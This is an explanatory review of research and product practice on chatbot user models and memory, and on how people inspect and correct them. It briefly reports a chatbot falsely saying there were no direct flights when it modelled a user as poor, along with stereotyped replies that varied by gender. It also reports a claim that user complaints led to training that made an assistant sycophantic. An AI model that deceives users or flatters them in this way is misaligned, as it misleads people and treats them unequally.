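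Some of the replies changed in substance as well as tone. When the researchers asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its internal activity to represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights. A user whom the model already represented as poor might get the same false answer and couldn't tell why from the reply.

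### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people tried the system. All had university degrees, and most were students or researchers. They asked for help with an outfit for a birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a dashboard they could only look at for another, and a dashboard with controls for the third.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard averaged 78% accuracy on people's age, gender and education. Eight of the 19 participants were surprised that the chatbot had a user model at all or that it was so accurate. But a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women, and presumably none was over 64. The 78% is therefore weak evidence that the model could tell these people apart. Averaged over all turns, the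 dashboard was less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

A dashboard can accurately show what a model assumes about a user even when the assumption is wrong. One man noticed that the dashboard listed him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The display was useful to him because it explained the bad suggestions and gave him a way to correct them.

Participants also used the controls to find out what the chatbot would tell other people. When one participant set his status to low, the chatbot cut the 10-day Maldives itinerary he had asked for to eight days. Nearly half of the participants found biased replies. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way, but only by making the chatbot's model of her less accurate. She was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match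 my profile".

Ten participants connected their trust in the chatbot with how accurately it modelled them, but finding stereotypes often lowered their trust. The loss of trust seems better justified than the gain, since a chatbot that correctly represents someone as a 25-year-old woman may still write her a poor exercise plan. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the outfits, itineraries or plans, so the study can't show whether people trusted the advice as much as it deserved.

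On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0, and they were more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot. But they filled in questionnaires only after using the ordinary chatbot and after using the full dashboard, so the comparison can't separate the appeal of seeing the user model from the appeal of changing it. Five people found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, although one participant said that hiding the model would be worse.

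### Deleting a sentence but not the inference

The chatbot in this study had no text profile of its users. It formed a hidden model of them from what they typed, and it could presumably still do so if they had a profile and deleted a sentence from it.

Suppose Ines deletes "Ines has type 2 diabetes" but leaves "wants low-sugar recipes", and then asks how to read a glucose monitor. The network may still represent her as diabetic, because the remaining text suggests that she is. Deletion would work better if the sentence were the only evidence. Replacing the sentence with "Ines cooks for her father, who has diabetes" might work better than deleting it, because the new sentence gives another explanation for the remaining clues.

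Chen and colleagues didn't test deletion, so this is an inference from how their chatbot behaved. A researcher could test it by training a probe for diabetes and reading it during the same conversation with the sentence in the profile, with the sentence deleted, and with the replacement. Comparing the replies would show whether any leftover inference affected them.

Direct controls on the hidden user model would avoid this problem, but only for traits someone has thought to look for. The dashboard had no probe for diabetes, and covering everything a network might infer about a person would take a very large number of probes.

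*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer methods that turn a model's internal activity into ordinary language. These methods feed one model's activity to a second model, which describes it or answers questions about it. In some versions, the second model is first trained on questions about what the first model was reading. Such a method could in principle produce the sentence "this user has diabetes" even if no one had trained a probe for diabetes.

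So far, the main users of these methods have been experts who audit AI systems for safety problems. Huang and colleagues found few interfaces for ordinary users, and they list personal user models as a speculative application. Ordinary users might struggle to judge such a description, because a fluent mistake by the second model would look just like a correct reading. Ines might then spend time correcting an inference her assistant never made. Designers would need to show that changing the activity also changes the replies, as Chen and colleagues did for their four traits.

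Huang and colleagues also note that earlier methods of explaining AI decisions often did little to reduce over-reliance or help people calibrate their trust. Explanations seem to work better when people have asked for them or when the system has just done something unexpected. The man who got suggestions for dresses had just seen the assistant do something unexpected, so he may have learned more from the dashboard than someone who opened it out of curiosity.

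### Knowing what to write instead

People can use a slider to correct a trait such as age, but they need words to correct a description of their goals or values. They may also see that an entry is wrong without knowing what should replace it.

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tests Tempo, a program that infers people's life goals from screenshots of their computers. It groups what happens on the screen into actions, actions into broader activities, and activities into goals. If someone works out whether they can afford to live in another city and looks up its schools, Tempo might infer that they want to move somewhere cheaper. But their goal may be to build a stable home for a growing family, and no number of screenshots can show which inference is correct.

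Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated 80% of its goals as accurate. A simpler version that went straight from screenshots to goals did almost as well, at 79%, though its goals were less representative as a set. Before the week began, people also answered 12 questions about things such as their roles, routines and sources of stress. With these answers, 87% of the goals reflected people's priorities, compared with 73% without them. This fits Rudström and Waern's finding that letting people describe their interests at the start helps. The answers could also mislead the program. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

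In a lab session after the week, participants could reword, merge or remove goals and move activities between goals. They edited one set of goals with the supporting activities and actions shown underneath, and another set with only the raw screenshots. With the activities and actions, 93% found the program's reasoning transparent enough, compared with 43% with the screenshots. But the two sets of goals came from different versions of the program, so the goals themselves may explain part of the difference.

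Some participants could tell that a goal was wrong but couldn't correct it. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives. Several others accepted goals they found validating without checking the evidence. Those goals could be flattering errors like the ones in Britland's experiment.

Being watched also changed what some people did. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp for the week. Their goals in Tempo may therefore partly have reflected how they wanted to appear. Tempo treats edits as constraints when it next updates the goals, but Sapkota and colleagues have not yet tested whether this makes later goals more accurate.

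In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) gave people suggestions to react to as they worked out their own values. In the first of two studies, 21 people commented on whether a simulated character collecting apples was behaving respectfully. A language model then inferred which features of the character's behaviour mattered to them and suggested others they might have overlooked. After responding, participants could revise their comments once. They also answered a question about an example that the system could not classify confidently. The system then used the whole conversation to predict how each person would judge new examples.

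The predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the guesses and suggestions. In the second study, nine people considered moral dilemmas facing a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study revised their comments, and only one of the nine in the second did. One person's revisions can't explain an average gain of 12 points across nine people, so much of the benefit must have come from the discussion.

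The discussion may also have changed what people thought. Participants judged the test examples afterwards, and several said the suggestions had altered their idea of respect. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people moving towards the system's description of them, as the children in Kerly and Bull's experiment may have moved towards the chatbot's ratings. Blair and colleagues see such changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may well be, but either reflection or persuasion could have raised prediction accuracy.

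People could sometimes teach a system their values faster by judging examples than by talking. In the car study, a small neural network that learned from 30 of a person's judgements was right 79% of the time. At the speed people worked, 30 judgements would take about seven minutes, while the discussion took more than 18. However, the network received each dilemma as a prepared list of 26 numbers, and it learned a set of weights that the person couldn't read. In the apple study, the discussion did better than a similar network, which was right only 59% of the time.

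### Choosing is easier than editing

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets people choose between pictures instead of describing what they want. Someone who asks for a hiking app icon might see versions with a mountain, a backpack or a pair of boots. The system adds their choice to a list of requirements, which they can add to or change, and uses the list to write a prompt for an image generator.

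The system selects questions by multiplying how much an answer matters by how uncertain it is. It measures uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely:

value of a question = importance × −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the estimated probability of each answer.

Ines's service could use the same method to decide what to ask her. Suppose it estimates that she is equally likely to want low-sugar recipes for herself or for her father, and that there is a 90% chance she wants full translations. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.33, so if both questions matter equally, it should ask about the recipes first. If the translations matter three times as much, their weighted score rises to 0.98, and it should ask about them first. Ines would then answer the most useful questions without having to read her whole profile to find them.

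Half of the 128 people recruited online used this system, and the other half wrote their own instructions for the image generator. The people using the system answered its questions 676 times and edited the list 156 times, or about 2.4 edits each. These edits were 98 additions and 58 changes, and made up 13% of their actions. They rejected all the pictures and typed something else in only about 5% of their answers. The pictures may have covered what most people wanted, or typing may have been too much trouble.

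People who used the system rated how well it helped them get the image they had in mind at 21.8 out of 28, while people who wrote their own instructions rated that method at 18.2. Those who used the system didn't find the task more demanding. Wen and colleagues compared the whole system with people writing their own instructions, so the result doesn't show how much the edits contributed. The list also described a single image, and people could see within minutes whether a change had helped. Correcting an assistant's long-term model of someone may be worth the effort only if the correction lasts for weeks.

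### Whether corrections last

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people aged 18 to 33 an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. Participants completed 1,093 sessions, in which they described an event and how they felt, and PAIR estimated their feelings and talked them through what to do. Every evening, a language model condensed the day into a note of up to 150 words, including any corrections, for PAIR to use in later sessions. Participants corrected PAIR's interpretations in their own words but did not correct the note itself.

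Participants wrote 44 corrections, in 4% of sessions. The study asked for a correction only when someone rated PAIR's understanding at 4 or below out of 7, so this doesn't show how often people would volunteer one. Thirty-seven of the corrections identified a fault in the system. Fifteen of these were about the emotion or tone, eight about the situation, eight about PAIR's memory and six about the kind of support it offered.

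Six participants said in interviews that PAIR had incorporated their feedback. Nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. One found that PAIR took a clarification into account at the time but didn't retain it. The evening note may partly explain this, because it had to summarize a whole day in 150 words and was written too late for a morning correction to affect that afternoon.

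It is unclear whether the corrections improved PAIR. Its estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt didn't become reliably more accurate over the two weeks. The average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, but people were also learning how to use the companion. Nine of them changed how they wrote or talked to it. One woman softened her wording because PAIR exaggerated her feelings, and she noticed that it described her as calmer after she gave feedback. This resembles the hunting that Kay hoped open models would prevent. If she and PAIR both keep adjusting, PAIR could end up underestimating how upset she is.

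On average, people felt worse after sessions in which they corrected PAIR and better after the others. They made corrections when they already felt misunderstood, so this doesn't mean that correcting PAIR did any harm.

Participants' ratings of how well PAIR understood them were also almost unrelated to the size of its errors in estimating their emotions (correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.10). Participants never saw the numerical estimates. They felt understood when PAIR asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. A companion could do both while keeping a poor record of someone, and a person who feels understood has little reason to check that record for mistakes.

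### Displaying memory and setting rules for it

Quan and colleagues recommend letting people see and edit what a companion remembers, with the source and date of each entry. Displaying memory may also change how people judge a chatbot, whether or not they edit anything. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos (2025) in which hidden memory lowered people's assessments of a chatbot and visible memory improved them.

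Seeing the memory might have let people check it, or it might only have reassured them. Researchers could test which explanation is right by planting errors in some of the displays.

Xu and colleagues let people decide in advance what an assistant should not remember. They collected 179 cases from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some of it, such as accounts of emotionally vulnerable moments, isn't on the usual lists of sensitive data. Their program, FENCE, lets people choose which categories to protect. When a conversation contains protected information, the assistant can use it to reply, but FENCE keeps information from that conversation out of long-term memory unless the person makes an exception.

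Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary memory management, which required them to find and remove entries afterwards. They found FENCE easier to use and more trustworthy, and it gave them a clearer idea of what the assistant would remember. All of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were more likely than most people to value FENCE.

A rule saves people from noticing each bad entry themselves, but it can also exclude good ones. If Ines had set a rule to protect her health information, the service might never have recorded that she was diabetic. It also might not have kept her preference for low-sugar recipes on Sundays, unless she had remembered to make an exception.

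## What deployed assistants remember, and what users can see and correct

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all carry information about people from one conversation to the next. Xu and colleagues describe much the same controls for all three. People can switch memory off, remove individual items, or start a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. They have to choose a temporary chat before they start typing, so it can't help someone who later realises they said too much. ChatGPT and Claude differ more in how much of their memory people can read than in these controls.

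### From a list to a summary that rewrites itself

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, it was a list of short notes that users could read in full and delete individually. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the 2026 version, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes went out of date and could contradict one another, as Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* points out.

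In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as its list of saved notes. Simon Willison, a software developer, got ChatGPT to print out what it was using. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes a long summary of his interests and habits, and statistics such as the share of his recent messages with "good interaction quality" (25%). When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives. He had been able to browse the saved notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but he couldn't do this with the summary. To keep a chat from influencing later ones, he had to archive it or turn the feature off.

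The version that OpenAI began releasing on 4 June 2026 relies mainly on dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT updates its memory as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". People can read a summary, type corrections and mark things they don't want ChatGPT to mention. Some can also switch back to the old list.

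The summary doesn't cover everything ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may also list the sources behind a reply, such as a past chat or an email, but that list can be incomplete too.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that this makes memory harder to check, because a wrong assumption is less visible than a wrong fact the user stated. Memory is harder to check than it was with the 2024 list, but easier than in 2025, because users can now read and correct a summary of information that Willison needed a special prompt to see.

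The Decoder also reports that ChatGPT used remembered facts correctly in 82.8% of OpenAI's tests with the new system, compared with 67.9% in 2025 and 41.5% in 2024. When the right answer depended on how much time had passed, it succeeded in 75.1% of tests, up from 52.2% a year earlier. These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what people have told it, not how often it remembers something false or whether corrections last.

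A correction could easily be lost if ChatGPT keeps rewriting its memory from old chats. Suppose Ines corrects the line about diabetes in her summary but keeps her conversations from the spring. The next rewrite may draw on the same questions about low-sugar cooking that caused the mistake. Some users of PAIR, an emotional-support companion, similarly found that it incorporated a clarification but later lost it.

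Deleting information is also complicated, because ChatGPT may keep it in several places. OpenAI's help page describes what each action does.

| What the person does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears | Any separate saved memory from that chat |
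| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions of the information in past chats |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising replies from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the person turns memory on again |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that used the app's content |

To remove the diabetes line completely, Ines would have to delete it from her summary and saved memories, delete the chats it came from, and check her files and connected apps for it. She would lose her recipes along with the chats. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

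### Claude's topics and exclusions

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude's memory so that people can see everything Claude remembers about them, topic by topic, and edit or delete any of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). If the list is complete, it is closer to ChatGPT's original list than to ChatGPT's current summary.

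Claude also leaves some subjects, including health, ethnicity, religion and political beliefs, out of memory unless people switch on a setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that people who turn it on see a notice each time Claude saves something on one of these subjects. Claude never stores certain facts, such as criminal history, immigration status and government ID numbers.

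The notices could solve one of the main problems with editable profiles, which is that people rarely open them. Ines would learn about the diabetes line on the day it appeared, while she still remembered what she had asked. She would get no notice about her level of Italian, because it isn't a sensitive subject.

Anthropic says Claude's memory is on by default for free users and individual subscribers. Its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate feature that lets users ask Claude to search their earlier conversations. Claude may therefore still be able to find the original information after a user deletes a memory.

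### What ChatGPT wrote down about people

European law gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and some have donated theirs to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. The histories record each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, so the researchers could match each memory entry with the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

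Dash and colleagues searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries (4%); ChatGPT had created the rest without one. The search terms they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

In a larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 entries from 766 users and found signs of a request in an even smaller share, 0.6%. However, GPT-5 labelled them based on the entries themselves, which may not show that someone asked for them. Both results suggest that the "strong cues" in OpenAI's account were often much weaker than a request.

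In Dash and colleagues' data, 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained kinds that the law gives extra protection, most often health information. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless users asked it to. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on these categories.

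GPT-4o labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological information, and its labels matched the annotators' more often here (93%). This information was usually not very intimate. Of these entries, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals such as wanting to learn Italian, and only 14% recorded an emotion. But some entries were very personal, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

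Garimella likewise found that about 65% of entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The exceptions included a database password and lists of psychiatric drugs with their doses. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and only spot-checked the labels.

About 6% of the entries identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. More than a quarter of users had at least one such entry. Users who correct their own profiles can therefore expose other people. When Ines writes that she cooks for her diabetic father, her profile becomes more accurate, but it now contains his medical information, and he can't inspect or delete it.

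### Grounded in the conversation but false

Dash and colleagues also checked how closely the entries matched what people had written. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared in the person's conversations or earlier memories. The figure was 47% when they compared each entry only with the message that prompted it.

Matching an entry's words to the user's message and earlier memories can't show that the entry is true. Suppose Ines writes, "My father has type 2 diabetes. What can he eat?" and the assistant wrongly records, "User has type 2 diabetes." Four of the entry's five words appear in her message, for a score of 80%. If an earlier memory contains the word "user", the score rises to 100%.

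Dash and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the person's history.

| GPT-4o's verdict | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The 65 people averaged about 32 entries each, so about three entries per person would fall into the bottom two groups. Some of those may have been correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files. In one weakly supported case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend.

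Even an entry that follows directly from someone's words can be wrong about them. People write fiction, play roles and hold mistaken beliefs about themselves. Garimella found an entry recording a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. The entry could accurately record a false belief. Other entries become outdated within a month of ChatGPT writing them.

A set of true entries can also be misleading. Willison's summary described him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans, and he protested that he had other interests. The summary reflected his conversations with ChatGPT, which cover only part of his life.

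One mistake may also lead to another. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, and their broadest comparison counts those earlier memories as part of the user's history. If an assistant wrongly recorded that Ines had diabetes and then inferred that she needed a glucose monitor, the first entry would make the second look well supported.

To measure accuracy, researchers would have to ask people about their own entries, as Bashir and colleagues did with advertising interests. Neither analysis included this step. If we generously assume that all the entries GPT-4o rated as stated, paraphrased or logically inferred were true and the rest were false, the average list would be 91% accurate. By the break-even calculation, someone who fixed 60% of the wrong entries they reviewed would improve the list only if they spoiled fewer than 6% of the right ones. That should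 be manageable for facts such as who has diabetes, but it may be harder for descriptions of someone's character.

### The profiles that Bing hid

In April 2025, Mikhail Parakhin, who had led AI work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, described an early attempt to let users see and edit their profiles. Users took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team hid the profiles. Parakhin called people "ridiculously sensitive", but he had argued with his team about the decision only until they showed him his own profile, which "triggered me something awful", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*.

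Accounts differ on which product Parakhin meant. The Decoder presents it as ChatGPT, while Willison identifies it as Bing. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton* notes that Parakhin worked closely with OpenAI but that it is unclear how far he speaks for the company. That uncertainty matters most for his further claim that users' reactions led to training that made the assistant extremely sycophantic.

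Some people have concluded that users reject unflattering truths. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, finds Parakhin's explanation plausible because people who treat an assistant as a conversation partner won't want it to criticise their personality. If this is right, letting users edit their profiles would gradually make the profiles more flattering and less accurate.

However, the story doesn't show that the entries were true. A search engine or chatbot has access to only a small part of someone's behaviour, too little to judge narcissism well. Someone who wasn't narcissistic would have just as much reason to object. Parakhin also gave no figures for how many users saw their profiles or complained. A better test would be to have close friends rate each person, then check whether people delete unflattering entries as often when their friends agree with the entry as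 when their friends reject it.

The episode also supports a different lesson, that a company shouldn't keep descriptions it can't show to the people they describe. Hiding a profile stops the complaints, but the description can still influence replies, and the user, who knows most about the subject, can no longer correct it. The description may also be unnecessary. An assistant would learn more about how to reply from "prefers to hear what works in a draft before what doesn't" than from "has narcissistic tendencies", and few people would mind reading the first.

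One can reasonably object to applying this rule to everything. A note that someone may be at risk of harming themselves could help an assistant respond carefully but distress the person who reads it. Some of OpenAI's uses of context for rare, high-risk situations are separate from its memory controls and continue when people turn memory off. A ban on hidden notes also wouldn't remove the hidden user model, so an assistant might still treat someone as a narcissist without any written entry. These objections support narrow exceptions, but they wouldn't justify hiding ordinary guesses about personality.

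### What users believe and what they do

Many people don't know that their assistant keeps a memory they could correct. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only until the end of a conversation. Others thought it meant the company trained the model on their chats. Several said they didn't know how it worked, and one AI researcher had never used it.

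These beliefs affect what people do. People who think each conversation starts afresh have no reason to look for a list of memories, and may disclose more. Others may see no point in deleting anything because they think their words have already gone into the model's training. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another doubted that deleting a memory on the screen would delete it from the company's database.

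Some participants controlled what they typed instead of managing memories. They left out sensitive details, removed names, or started a new conversation when the assistant kept returning to an old instruction. These habits protect privacy, but they don't correct anything the assistant has already stored.

Xu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they watched 15 people try to stop an assistant from retaining something. With ordinary memory controls, only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. In ChatGPT, deleting the conversation could have left a saved memory in place.

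Asking in the chat is worth trying. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that it works with some services, while others have more complicated controls. Knowing whether it worked is harder. One of Xu and colleagues' participants deleted both the memory and the conversation and still wasn't sure the information had gone. Another tested the chatbot by asking what it remembered. Some people in their survey had done nothing because they didn't know what would help.

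Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted more control at every stage. They asked to approve new memories, to learn which old memory an update had replaced, and to see which memories had shaped a reply. They also wanted to see and delete the assistant's inferences about them, and one wanted to know how confident the assistant was in each. Showing confidence would help people find the doubtful entries, which are most worth checking. But others wanted coarser controls, and one wanted no memory at all.

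Approving every entry could become tiresome. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT created a memory for about one message in eleven. If Ines had to approve each one, she would probably start clicking "accept" without reading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more control can mean more mental effort, and suggest that systems ask users about key decisions and handle the rest automatically.

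### Requiring memory to be editable

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 systems that carry out tasks over several steps. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, they propose that regulators require AI agents to have memory that people can inspect and edit. They argue that memory can contain wrong inferences, that attackers might expose private information in it, and that people are vulnerable when an agent has information they don't.

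Feng and colleagues accept that companies already have reasons to offer editable memory, since it makes products easier to use. They still want the law to require it, because a company might otherwise remove the feature for convenience or under commercial pressure. If Parakhin's account is right, Bing did something similar when users complained.

They also want regulators to stop companies from hiding the controls in menus, perhaps by limiting how many clicks it takes to reach them. Mozilla's experiment with its one-click feedback button suggests that this would help. European law already gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but that right is of little use if they can't find the controls.

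A rule like this would need to define what counts as memory. A company could let people edit every sentence of a summary while its assistant also drew on chats and inferences that the summary left out. Feng and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators check whether such controls work as they should. An evaluator could, for example, correct a mistake in a test account, wait for the next rewrite, and see whether it came back.

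### Leaving information out from the start

Xu and colleagues argue that assistants should keep sensitive information out of memory by default. People often don't know what an assistant has kept, and they disclose things when they are upset or half asleep. Their program, FENCE, therefore starts with all 15 of its protected categories switched on. Claude's default is similar but covers fewer subjects.

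The main drawback is that an assistant will forget things people want it to remember. A nut allergy is health information, but most people with one would want a recipe service to remember it. Software also makes mistakes about what is sensitive. Xu and colleagues tested four language models on 1,300 messages. The model that was best at finding protected information caught 94% of it, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong.

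FENCE magnifies these mistakes because it excludes the whole conversation. One participant pointed out that a long-running chat might contain months of unrelated information. The participant also noted that a writer might want an assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, which the software could correctly label as sensitive. People can make exceptions, but they have to notice that they need one.

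Dash and colleagues try to solve the problem even earlier, with a tool that suggests less revealing ways to ask a question. It changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, the researchers judged that nearly all the rewrites revealed less about the user and that about nine in ten still got a useful answer.

Ines could likewise ask, "What can someone with type 2 diabetes eat?" The assistant would have less reason to record that she was diabetic, and her father's illness would stay out of her profile. But it wouldn't suggest low-sugar recipes the following Sunday unless she asked again.
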